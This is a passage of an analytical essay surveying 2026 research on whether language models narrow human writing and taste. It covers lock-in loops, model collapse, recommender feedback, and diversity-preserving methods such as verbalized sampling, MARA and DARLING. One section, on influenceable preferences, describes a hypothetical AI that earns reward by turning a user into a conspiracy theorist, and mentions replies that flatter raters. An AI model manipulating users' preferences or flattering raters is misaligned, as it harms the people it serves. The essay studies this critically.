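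In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) make one of the strongest claims, that language models may shape how people think as well as how they write. They argue that the models mirror the dominant patterns in their training data, and that people converge as they increasingly rely on the same models. They also argue that chatbots differ from earlier tools such as books. Readers have to absorb a book's ideas and fit them to what they already know, which leaves room for individual differences, whereas a chatbot can deliver a finished argument. They accept that some standardization is useful, for example when it helps people coordinate or reduces prejudice against nonstandard dialects.

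People's own writing and tastes may plausibly be moving towards the models, but much of the evidence concerns text that a model wrote or rewrote. Someone who has a chatbot write a report may put less thought into it without adopting the chatbot's way of thinking. To detect a change in taste, researchers would have to assign people to different chatbots for several months and ask them, before and after, to choose between unlabelled passages in several styles. They would also need to check whether people could identify the machine-written passages, since someone who recognizes a chatbot's style may reject it on principle.

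## Does the narrowing feed on itself?

If people pick up a chatbot's habits, and developers then train the next chatbot on what those people write and choose, a slight narrowing could grow with every round. Experiments on assisted writing support only the first half of this loop, in which models influence people. For the narrowing to feed on itself, that influence must also reach later models through their training data, and each round must strengthen the pattern.

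### Counting the same opinion twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* contains the most detailed model of such a loop. Qiu and colleagues imagine a group of users and one AI, all estimating an unknown number μ. In each round, everyone takes a noisy measurement of μ. Each user's private estimate is the average of their own measurements, so it becomes more reliable over time.

Each user also has a combined estimate, which takes account of what the AI reports. The two sources count in proportion to their precision, a measure of confidence that should rise with the amount of evidence. If the private estimate is m with precision p, and the AI reports a with precision q, then

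combined estimate = (p × m + λ₂ × q × a) / (p + λ₂ × q)

where λ₂ is the user's trust in the AI. A trust of 0 means ignoring the AI, and a trust of 1 means accepting its stated confidence in full. The combined estimate has precision p + λ₂q, so listening to the AI always makes the user more confident. The AI forms its own combined estimate in the same way from the users' combined estimates, with a trust of λ₁ in each user. In a real system, λ₁ would correspond to the strength of preference training.

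Everyone wrongly treats these reports as independent evidence. Say a user's estimate is 12. The AI learns this, and its report moves slightly towards 12. The user takes the report as fresh support for 12 and becomes more confident. The AI then learns from the more confident user, although nobody has measured anything new. Qiu and colleagues think this resembles real life, because users tend to see chatbots as objective third parties, and developers treat people's preferences as if the models had not influenced them.

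With N participants, the AI adds up the confidence of N − 1 users, discounted by λ₁, and each user takes the total back, discounted by λ₂. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies old confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The critical point is

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

For 100 users and one AI, N is 101, so trust just above 0.1 on both sides is enough to cross it.

| Trust on both sides (100 users) | Old confidence after one trip | After ten trips |
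|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | a quarter as strong | about a millionth as strong |
| 0.1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.2 | 4 times as strong | about a million times as strong |

Below the critical point, the echoes fade and new measurements bring the group's combined estimate to the truth. Above it, confidence grows exponentially with the number of rounds, while the real evidence grows only linearly. New measurements soon have almost no effect, and the group is stuck with an estimate that depends mostly on its earliest measurements.

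The theorem appears to contain a misprint. As written, the private estimate never settles on μ above the critical point. That cannot be right, because the average of a person's own measurements approaches μ no matter whom the person trusts. The proof is about the combined estimate, and the theorem makes sense if we read it as being about that estimate too.

The group locks in a belief that the paper calls "false", meaning only that the combined estimate will almost certainly not be exactly right, though it could be very close. With 100 users and trust of 0.2, the equations give a typical final error of less than a tenth of the error in one measurement, because the AI averages 100 people's early measurements before the estimate freezes. The more serious problem is that the group could no longer correct its estimate if μ changed, or if the early measurements shared an error that later ones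 did not.

The critical point may also be harder to reach than it looks. With a million users, trust of 0.001 on both sides would be enough, but only if the AI adds up users' confidence without limit. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. If the AI gave all its users together the weight of one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the number of users would cancel out. For lock-in to occur, users would then have to trust the AI more than themselves (λ₂ above 1). Nobody has measured these trust values for a real chatbot.

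Qiu and colleagues also extend the result to changing trust, provided that trust changes slowly and the loop stays above the critical point. A backlash like the one that may have turned podcasters against "delve" could push the loop below that point.

### When there is no right answer

Taste has no true value μ for people to get wrong, but the equations still work if each user measures a personal preference, such as how ornate prose should be on a scale from 0 to 10. With 100 users and trust of 0.05, each user's combined estimate would keep roughly 70% of its weight on that user's own taste, so people would stay different. With trust of 0.2, that weight would shrink towards zero, and everyone would end up close to a weighted average of the group's early tastes. A later change in anyone's taste would then hardly matter.

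People probably don't form tastes this way. Someone who dislikes ornate prose can tell without asking a chatbot. The model fits better when people are unsure what others expect, such as how a cover letter should sound. In that case, a chatbot's version is some evidence of the norm, but a person could easily overlook that the chatbot learned it from people who had asked chatbots the same question.

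In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a related loop in which people also influence one another. In their model, people who talk to each other eventually agree even without an AI. Adding an AI changes whose early opinions count most in the final agreement. Acemoglu and colleagues judge the result against the simple average of everyone's initial beliefs. For taste, we could treat that average as a fair compromise and departures from it as distortions, even if no answer is true.

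They find that if the AI is retrained slowly, some ways of weighting its training data bring the group closer to the fair average across a wide range of social networks. If it is retrained too quickly, no weighting does so reliably, because the AI keeps learning from opinions it has just shaped. Several local AIs, each trained on one community or subject, do better than a single global one. But the model assumes that everyone ends up agreeing, so it can't be used to test whether tastes converge.

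### A simulated population

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and an authority they consulted about four opinions from a Reddit debating forum, such as the view that population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority saw what people in the group believed and reported a belief of its own. Each person then revised their view, following instructions on how far to trust the authority. Another model scored every belief from 0 to 1.

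On all four topics, the group lost most of its variety and ended near 0.1 or 0.9. Eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs gave similar results.

This is weak evidence about people. The instructions to the simulated people described the authority as having expertise and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. Those rules would push anyone away from the middle of the scale. One language model also played everybody, and as we have seen, a single model often gives the same answer.

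The results don't match the formal model either. The group's average opinion on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by staying on the Supreme Court rose from near 0.5 to near 0.9. The formal model only averages opinions, so it would have left a balanced group near the middle. Something other than double counting must have moved the group, perhaps the instructions or a bias in GPT-4.1 Nano toward one answer.

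### What users wrote after each new version

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 users over about a year, which also supplied many of Olmo 3's training stories. Qiu and colleagues had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, then used clustering software to arrange more than five million of them in a tree, with narrow clusters inside broader ones. They focused on the most value-laden 2.5% of concepts, those about morality, politics or religion.

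Their main measure takes two concepts at random and finds the smallest cluster that contains both. If the tree has T concepts and that cluster has S, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/S) / log(T)

In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 1 if the smallest cluster containing both concepts in each pair is the whole tree, and 0.5 if that cluster has 1,000 concepts.

If talking to chatbots narrows the range of concepts people bring to them, diversity should fall over time. Among value-laden concepts, diversity fell for GPT-4 users but rose for GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. Users may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other during the year. Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference for value-laden concepts, but they have no other explanation.

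They then looked at three dates on which the site switched to a new version of a model, using a method called regression kink design. It fits one curve to the data before the date and another to the data after it, and compares the slopes where they meet:

kink = slope just after the switch − slope just before it

If diversity had been rising by 0.01 a month and then began falling by 0.02 a month, the kink, or change in slope, would be −0.03. The method relies on most other influences changing gradually, which would bend the curve smoothly rather than produce a kink. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. The paper's abstract calls these "sudden but sustained drops", but the method detects a change in slope, which can happen without an immediate fall.

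The result for the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 depends on the measure. Of the five alternative measures, only one showed a significant downward turn, and another pointed upwards.

The method's main weakness is that it can't separate the effect of the switch from the effect of anything else that changed abruptly around the same date. Everyone on the site switched at once, so no users stayed on the old version for comparison. Qiu and colleagues accept that designs based on dates have this problem and call their evidence early-stage.

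Even a real effect of the switch would not establish a loop. A new version might refuse more requests or write better code, and users would immediately change what they ask for, without any learning from users. The analysis also measures which subjects people raise, not their views on them, and someone can raise the same moral question every week while changing their mind about it.

Qiu and colleagues checked whether individuals changed by following the most active 1% of users and estimating the effect of each additional version switch, allowing for the date, the user's language and other differences. All six measures pointed towards less diversity, but only two were statistically significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.030). The main measure was not (p = 0.07). The agreement among the six is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the measures overlap and use many of the same conversations.

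### Models that learn from models

A loop can also form without any change in people's tastes. Model-written text ends up on the web or in training sets, and the next model learns from it. The damage this can do is usually called *model collapse*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data.

The basic cause is sampling error. Suppose one metaphor in a thousand compares time to a sandwich. A sample of 1,000 metaphors will lack that comparison about 37% of the time. If a new model learns only from such a sample, it cannot recover the comparison, and neither can its successors. Common metaphors almost never disappear this way, so the ones lost are mainly rare.

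The same thing happens when someone draws n numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws n more from the new curve, and so on. The estimated variance is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but the errors do not cancel, because a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original. The typical variance halves about every six generations when n is 10, and about every 140 generations when n is 200.

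Keeping the old data changes the outcome. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, compare the two cases. If each generation's data replace the previous data, the variance eventually reaches zero. If they are added to everything collected so far, including the original human data, the expected variance settles at a fraction of its original value:

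fraction left = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

That is about 84% for ten numbers per generation and over 99% for 200. The human share of the pool still keeps shrinking, but each new generation also makes up a smaller share than the last, so its errors do less damage.

The web is closer to the second case, since some old pages remain when new ones appear. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, so a developer who favours well-linked sites would collect less AI text.

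AI text on the web also seems to be less varied in meaning. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language websites first archived between August 2022 and May 2025. Sites with AI-generated or AI-assisted text were 33% more similar to one another than other sites were. Both similarity scores were very low, at 0.070 and 0.053, because random websites have little in common. A difference in subject matter could explain some of the gap. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text and similarity of writing style, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed that distinct styles were disappearing.

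Some researchers think keeping human data is not enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. But that result is about accuracy, and a model can stop improving without its output becoming less varied.

Selection is a greater threat to taste. Qiao and colleagues proved that if each generation keeps only the outputs closest to a preferred target, the variance falls to zero, rapidly at first and then very slowly, even when all the old data remain in the pool. They are mainly concerned with hospitals and banks that check synthetic data against their own unrepresentative records, but they point out that choosing outputs by human preference has a similar effect. A filter that screens images for beauty and a reward model that picks the best of several answers would both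 count as selection. However, the proof assumes a single fixed target, and people who choose what to publish have many different targets.

### Does a habit grow when a model trains on itself?

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait becomes stronger when models train on their predecessors' output. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) The researchers gave small models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or a gushing, mystical tone. They then trained each new model on the previous model's answers and had GPT-4o mini score how strongly the new model showed the trait.

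With supervised fine-tuning, the trait usually faded or stayed about the same. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples, but nearly vanished when the model had learned it from 26. Training on free-standing documents, which is closer to how a model learns from the web, amplified the trait in only 12 of 270 runs. When a trait did grow, the text usually became incoherent, and one model ended up expressing its optimism almost entirely in emojis.

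With preference optimization, by contrast, the trait often grew until it was extreme when Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted each round from the original model instead of continuing from the latest one. So a company that keeps tuning one model on fresh preferences runs a larger risk of this growth than one that regularly starts again from the original.

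The experiment assumes that users always prefer the newer answers, but real users might tire of constant optimism. A stronger trait is also not the same as less variety. As the traits grew, the models' answers at first became less predictable, and they narrowed only in the runs where the text broke down.

In one real case, a habit of mentioning goblins passed from one OpenAI model to the next through model-written answers in the fine-tuning data. This didn't require any change in users' taste.

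### What recommender systems show

Recommender systems, which suggest songs, products or videos, have operated in a complete feedback loop for years. They learn from people's choices, influence what people choose next, and then train on those new choices.

In *Temperature Zero for Culture*, the data essayist Lauren Leek (2026) explains why such a system might favour safe suggestions. Many recommenders try to minimize the average squared error of their predictions. Suppose a listener is equally likely to rate a jazz album 0 or 10. Predicting 5 gives a squared error of 25 either way, while predicting 10 gives an average of 50, so the system predicts 5. A bland album that everyone rates 6 will then rank higher. A few jazz recordings in the listener's history would show which rating to expect, so Leek goes too far in arguing that more data cannot solve this. The essay's figures on how similar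 London's high streets are cannot show a feedback loop, because they come from a single point in time.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, used Amazon purchases to model shoppers and a recommender that retrains on what they buy. In the simulation, each shopper bought a wider range of products, but shoppers as a group concentrated on fewer products. With some recommenders, shoppers' purchases also became more alike.

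The same team reached a different conclusion about individuals a few months later. For *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) added music data from Last.fm and varied how often people followed recommendations. At the end of the simulation, people who followed recommendations more often tended to have more varied purchases or listening. Over time, however, each person's variety fell with every recommender the team tested. Both findings can be true because someone can start with more variety than another person, lose some every month, and still finish with more. The effect on the group depended on the recommender and the data.

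Some of that decline may come from the rules that determined what the simulated people chose on their own. When they ignored the recommender, 40% of the options they considered were items popular with everyone and another 40% were ones they had often chosen before. Those rules favour repetition with or without a recommender. This explanation fits Barlacchi and colleagues' report that following recommendations more often mainly changed the level of variety and had little effect on how it developed over time.

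Findings from field research on real users also conflict. The 2026 paper cites Lee and Hosanagar, who found that recommendations broadened individual choices but concentrated overall demand. It also cites Anderson and colleagues and Holtz and colleagues, who found that recommendations made individual listening less diverse. So the loop does not narrow everything, even where it certainly exists.

Recommenders are also an imperfect guide to chatbots. Qiu and colleagues point out that a recommender tailors its suggestions to each person, whereas developers mostly tune a chatbot on everyone's preferences together. A chatbot's loop would therefore tend to make people more alike, rather than leave them in separate niches as a recommender can. Personalized chatbots might behave more like recommenders.

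### Preferences that the system has shaped

When a system helps to form people's preferences, as in all these loops, developers have to decide which preferences to train on. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that standard methods assume fixed preferences. In their example, Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more.

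Suppose the AI aims to satisfy whatever Bob wants at each moment. The first conspiracy theory loses it 100 points because Bob dislikes it, but each later one earns 100 because his preferences have changed by then. Over three or more steps, the AI scores highest by changing his preferences.

Training on Bob's original preferences avoids this but can create what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected his preferences, the AI will score best by keeping him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Collecting new preferences every year may not help, because by then Bob may sincerely ask for more of the same, and his answers will look like a fresh endorsement.

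The same could happen with prose. A reader who has spent a year reading smooth, tidy chatbot text may come to rate it above anything rougher. A developer cannot tell from those ratings whether the reader always had this taste, acquired it from chatbots, or would have acquired it anyway. Changing someone's taste is not necessarily wrong, since a good music teacher does it too.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight aims for an AI whose users' preferences can change. Each either rewards influence that people might object to or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. One of the most appealing aims lets the AI act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would be at least as satisfied as they would be without the AI. In Bob's case, the AI can meet this condition only by doing nothing.

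These arguments concern what training rewards, and a model may not learn everything that would earn a reward. Preference training for style usually scores one reply at a time, so it gives a model little reward for changing a reader's taste over months. Some of the problem remains, because a reply can still flatter the rater who is about to score it. Tastes can also drift through exposure alone, even if training doesn't reward the change.

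### Observed loops and modelled ones

Researchers have observed only one feedback loop in full, the one through recommender systems, and they disagree about whether it narrows what people choose. They have also seen a verbal habit pass from one model to its successor and measured how much AI text is now available to train future models. So far, they have shown collapse from repeated training on model output only in proofs and laboratory experiments, most of them under harsher conditions than developers face.

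The evidence for a feedback loop through users' beliefs comes mainly from modeling. An analysis of WildChat conversations gives some reason to look for the loop, but it cannot tell whether its results come from a chatbot having absorbed its users' views or simply from the chatbot being new. Nobody has traced a taste from a model to its users, into the next model's training data, and back to users in a stronger form. The word "delve" did spread from chatbots into unscripted speech, but both people and models later used it less.

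## Can the narrowing be undone, and by whom?

Users can change what they ask for, but only developers can change how a model is trained or how it responds by default. Prompts can recover a good deal of variety, and new training methods have preserved it in experiments without an obvious loss of quality. So far there is little sign that either has made the responses of the most widely used chatbots more varied.

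### Asking for five answers with probabilities

The best-known prompt for this purpose is verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their account of typicality bias. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In a stronger version, the user asks only for unusual answers, each with a probability below 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues think that asking a model for several answers with their probabilities relieves the pressure to produce a single typical answer. In their account, a tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt. For one joke, that is the most typical joke, but for several jokes with probabilities, it is a set that resembles the range of jokes in the pretraining text. They tested this by asking Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities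 were close to how often each state appeared in a large pretraining collection, whereas ordinary requests for a state mostly produced a few states such as California and Texas.

With verbalized sampling, the average difference in meaning between answers was 1.6 to 2.1 times as large as with an ordinary prompt for poems, stories and jokes. In one example, the prompt was to write a story that begins "Without a goodbye". With the ordinary prompt, three stories were all about a woman called Elara who vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about a friend who emails to say he is moving to Patagonia, another was about the last star in the universe going out, and a third was about a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

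Zhang and colleagues also report that the method retains 66.8% of the base model's diversity, against 23.8% for an ordinary prompt. Both figures are for one task (continuing poems) and one model (the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after preference optimization), so they don't show how much diversity a prompt can recover in other chatbots or on other tasks.

Some of the gain in diversity comes from asking for several answers at once, since the model can avoid repeating what it has just written. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and included a prompt that asked for a list without probabilities.

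| Task | One answer at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list achieved nearly all the improvement. Asking for probabilities as well mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) independently tested verbalized sampling and found that it did about as well as asking for many answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when asked for a list and 87% when asked for probabilities too. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92% and 94%. Both sets of results may be right, because simple questions with known answers are a poor stand-in for stories.

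The basic version lowered writing quality somewhat, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though less for larger models. A variant that has the model reason first improved both quality and variety in the larger models. Even then, the user has to choose among five answers, and if most people choose the river metaphor, their finished work will be as alike as before.

### Random strings and reworded requests

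Another approach is to make the choice partly random. *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a paper from Sakana AI, instructs the model to write a random string of characters and derive its answer from that string. To flip a coin, for example, a model might add up numbers that stand for the characters and answer "heads" if the total is even. A model that favours "heads" may not favour strings with even totals, so the bias largely disappears.

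Sakana AI reports that some reasoning models came close to true random sampling this way. The method also maintained quality while beating other approaches in all six categories of NoveltyBench, a test of how many meaningfully different answers a model gives to one request. It works best with highly capable models. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, in which a small model reasons in a randomly chosen language each time. As the number of answers grew towards 200, this method kept producing new ones for longer than reasoning in any single language did.

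Simpler changes of wording also have an effect, but the effect depends on how spread is measured. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt on 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. It raised one measure of spread, roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings varied, from 13.8 to 44.8. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

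When a language model sorted the same answers by their central idea, the gain in variety was much less clear. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the share it could not classify roughly doubled, so some of the new variety may just be answers that are hard to understand. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the metaphors were any good.

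Users who ask chatbots for something unusual may still get the same answer as each other. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits, up from four for "a fruit", but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

### What the Olmo 3 result rules out

These results seem to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without retraining the model. But their evidence is much narrower than that conclusion. It comes from the test in which they switched off the Think models' reasoning. They did not try asking for several answers at once or rewording the requests.

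Jiang and colleagues' original call for changes in training had a similar weakness. They had tried only min-p, a sampling rule that discards unlikely word fragments, and found that most answers stayed alike. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one method's failure is no evidence that others would fail. They also point out that a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers found no gain in diversity from the method.

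| Study | What changed | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Reasoning switched off | 16 separate answers to an unchanged request | No recovery on most tasks |
| Jiang and colleagues | Sampling rule | 50 separate answers to an unchanged request | 61% of pairs still above 0.8 similarity |
| Zhang and colleagues | Request for five answers with probabilities | 30 answers, written in sets of five | 67% of base diversity on poems, against 24% |
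| Schaeffer and colleagues | Wording of the request | 50 separate answers from each model | Wider spread, but no clear rise in the number of ideas |

Of the four attempts, only the two that worked changed the request. So training has narrowed what a model says in reply to a plain request, but many of the alternatives are still in the model, and a different request can bring them out. Karouzos and colleagues are right that the narrowing is in the weights, but that doesn't mean prompting can't get around it.

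Asking for alternatives has limits. Even with verbalized sampling, Tülu 3 lost diversity during supervised fine-tuning. Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training also left models worse at arguing the other side when told to. This suggests that training can damage a model's ability to produce some alternatives so badly that asking for them no longer helps.

### Giving every good answer the same chance

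Developers can instead change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues' diagnosis was that ordinary preference optimization, even when it works perfectly, favours answers that score slightly higher or were already common. Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA, changes the rewards so that the best mix gives all good answers equal probability. In each round of training:

1. The model writes a batch of answers, and the reward model scores them.
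2. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer, such as a high percentile of the scores in the batch.
3. Among the good answers, the algorithm picks the one that the reference model finds most probable. This is the anchor, z.
4. Every good answer y gets a new reward, while the other answers keep their old ones.
5. Training continues as usual with these rewards.

The new reward is

new r(y) = r(z) + β × log(q(z)/q(y))

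so a good answer gets a larger bonus the rarer it was in the reference model. Putting this into the formula for the best mix gives

p(y) ∝ q(y) × e^(r(z)/β) × q(z)/q(y) = q(z) × e^(r(z)/β)

The answer's own probability, q(y), cancels out, leaving the same value for every good answer. In the earlier example, the reference model gives two correct answers 30% and 2% of the time. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and β at 0.1, the rare answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.27. The best mix then contains about 50% of each, instead of 94% of the common answer and 6% of the rare one.

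In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to output either 1 or 2 at random. All but one run with ordinary training settled on a single number, while many runs with MARA produced the two numbers almost equally often.

GX-Chen and colleagues summarize MARA as improving diversity "with no loss in quality". Their test on chat requests supports the claim about quality better than the one about diversity. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained with MARA and the standard KL penalty, scored higher on a separate reward model than it did after ordinary training. It gave 4.14 distinct kinds of answer per request, against 3.88 to 3.96 after ordinary training, but the difference is within the margin of error. A version with a different penalty gave 4.62. Neither version increased the average difference in meaning between answers.

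One possible reason is that MARA, like typicality bias, acts on exact texts, not ideas. If there were fifty good sentences about a river and one about a thief, giving each sentence an equal chance would make 98% of the output about the river.

### Rewarding answers for being different

Other methods measure variety directly. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which pairs of answers a model learns from. Usually, the preferred answer is the highest-scoring one in a pool and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring. This method instead prefers the most unusual of the high-scoring answers and rejects the most predictable of the low-scoring ones. Counting more answers as high-scoring increases variety but lowers quality.

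Their headline result is a 74.6% gain in diversity over direct preference optimization, for a 6.4% fall in the reward model's score, but the trained model only had to list five words that might appear in a story with a given title. The original Llama model, not the trained one, then wrote one-paragraph stories from those lists. These stories had only 15% more distinct words than stories written from direct preference optimization's lists, and scored about 2% lower.

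*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that multiplies an answer's quality score by a diversity score. A classifier decides which answers in a group mean essentially the same thing, and an answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. Suppose two of four jokes about programming play on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two are unlike any other joke in the group. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so it keeps two-thirds of its quality score, while the other two jokes keep all of theirs. Because DARLING multiplies the scores, a bad answer scores low even if it is unusual.

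| Model and training | Win rate on general requests | Distinct answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before further training | 32% | 5.28 |
| Quality reward only | 49% | 2.08 |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 44% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, before further training | 45% | 2.95 |
| Quality reward only | 73% | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80% | 4.26 |

On these figures, DARLING does not reduce quality. Li and colleagues suggest that rewarding variety makes the model explore more during training and so find better answers. The figures may overstate the result, though, because GPT-4o judged the win rates and because the model was trained on a measure very close to the one used to test it. The classifier used in training learned from the same human labels as the one that counts distinct answers in the test.

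One of the paper's examples shows a drawback that the scores don't reflect. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need the whole thought process. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it suggests Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, but it always adds a long justification, which the user had asked it to leave out.

All these methods reward a model for varying its own outputs. If several companies used them, each chatbot might give more varied answers while all of them drew on the same few alternatives.

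### Serving more than one taste

A more ambitious remedy is to stop treating disagreement among raters as noise. Under pluralistic alignment, developers would build models to reflect the variety of people's values and opinions. Jo distinguishes three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the range of reasonable answers in one reply. A steerable model adopts whichever viewpoint the user requests. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as people in some population would.

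Jo tested the last of these with a one-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning it on the spread of Americans' answers to Pew surveys reduced its average distance from the public on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13. But a version Jo tuned on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people to name, say, something people read besides books, lost its ability to write creatively. Matching what people say in a survey could therefore damage the kind of variety that matters for taste, though a larger model might do better.

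Developers could also train a separate reward model for each group of raters. Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF does this, then trains one chatbot to please the least satisfied group as much as possible. This protects minorities but need not bring back bold writing, because a bland style that everyone finds tolerable may still be the choice that leaves nobody badly off. A personalized reward model scores answers for a particular user, so readers who like spare prose and those who like ornate prose can both get what they want.

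All of this requires data that preserve disagreement among raters. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings per answer, which show how evenly people split, but predicting who will like what also requires knowing who gave each rating. PRISM, the dataset from which Karouzos and colleagues took their contested topics, links people's ratings of chatbots to their backgrounds and stated preferences. Keeping individual ratings can help even without personalization. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, training on every rating reduced toxicity more than training on majority votes.

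The main objection to personalization is that it replaces one shared narrowing with many private ones. The amplification that turned a 60:40 split among raters into 98:2 would apply to one reader's choices too, so someone who prefers river metaphors 60% of the time could get them 98% of the time. Each reader would see less variety than they would have chosen and have fewer chances to find out that they like something else.

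Whether that is worse than a shared style depends on which harm one worries about more. Private narrowing is bad for a reader's own development, but it preserves differences between people, which later writers or models could draw on. A developer could also reduce the harm by tuning a model less strongly to each person or by mixing in answers from outside that person's usual taste. Studies of recommender systems, the closest evidence available, disagree on whether individuals' choices narrow.

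### Defaults and incentives

Even an excellent prompt does little if few people use it. Suppose 80% of answers about time compare it to a river, and 5% of users adopt a prompt that eliminates the comparison. The overall share falls only to 76%. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a company could reach everyone by adding such a prompt behind the scenes. With verbalized sampling, the company could have the model write five answers and show one at random, but the model would have to generate roughly five times as much text.

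Companies already use hidden instructions to correct style. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the model's frequent mentions of goblins, so it added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them. It also published a command that removes the instruction, but presumably very few people have run it.

Other defaults also affect variety, though nobody chose them for that purpose. Parikh tested 25 models with their default reasoning settings and with reasoning switched off, and 22 were more conventional with the defaults. On average, the models' default answers were as predictable as an answer that other models give 34% of the time, compared with 23% without reasoning. Parikh measured agreement with other models, which may be why the result differs from the one for Olmo 3. Programmers also can't always adjust the randomness of a model's answers. Of the 105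 models, 47 ignored a request for a temperature of zero, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5.

Companies have little commercial reason to change these defaults to restore variety, since users rarely notice its loss. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the usual quality tests miss it too, because a model can do well on them while giving the same answer every time. Varied essays or stories mostly benefit their readers, not the users who pay for the chatbot. Companies have more reason to fix a verbal tic such as the goblins, because individual users notice it and complain.

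Companies that depend on model-written training data have a reason to want diverse output. Zhang and colleagues had models write mathematics problems, then trained smaller models on them. Training on problems from ordinary prompts lowered the smaller models' average test score from 32.8% to 30.6%, while training on problems from the best version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%. But companies can get this diversity by changing the prompts they use internally, without changing the public chatbot.

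### Have released models become more varied?

Most of the 2026 evidence, however, suggests that the narrowing is increasing. Patel and colleagues found that different companies' models had converged, and for everyday requests this was clearest from 2025 onwards. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared two generations of models on news writing. The instruction-tuned models of 2025 used a narrower range of vocabulary and grammatical constructions than the older ones, while human news writing stayed about as varied as before.

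Products can also change without a new release, so Parikh repeated 31 of the one-word questions in September and October on 41 models first tested in July. The answers changed no more than expected from random variation.

Some of Anthropic's models are the clearest exceptions. On Parikh's measure of how predictable a model's answers are, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50%, while the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 25%. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41%, so there is no steady trend. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean more varied answers, as Claude Fable 5 showed by answering gouda every time.

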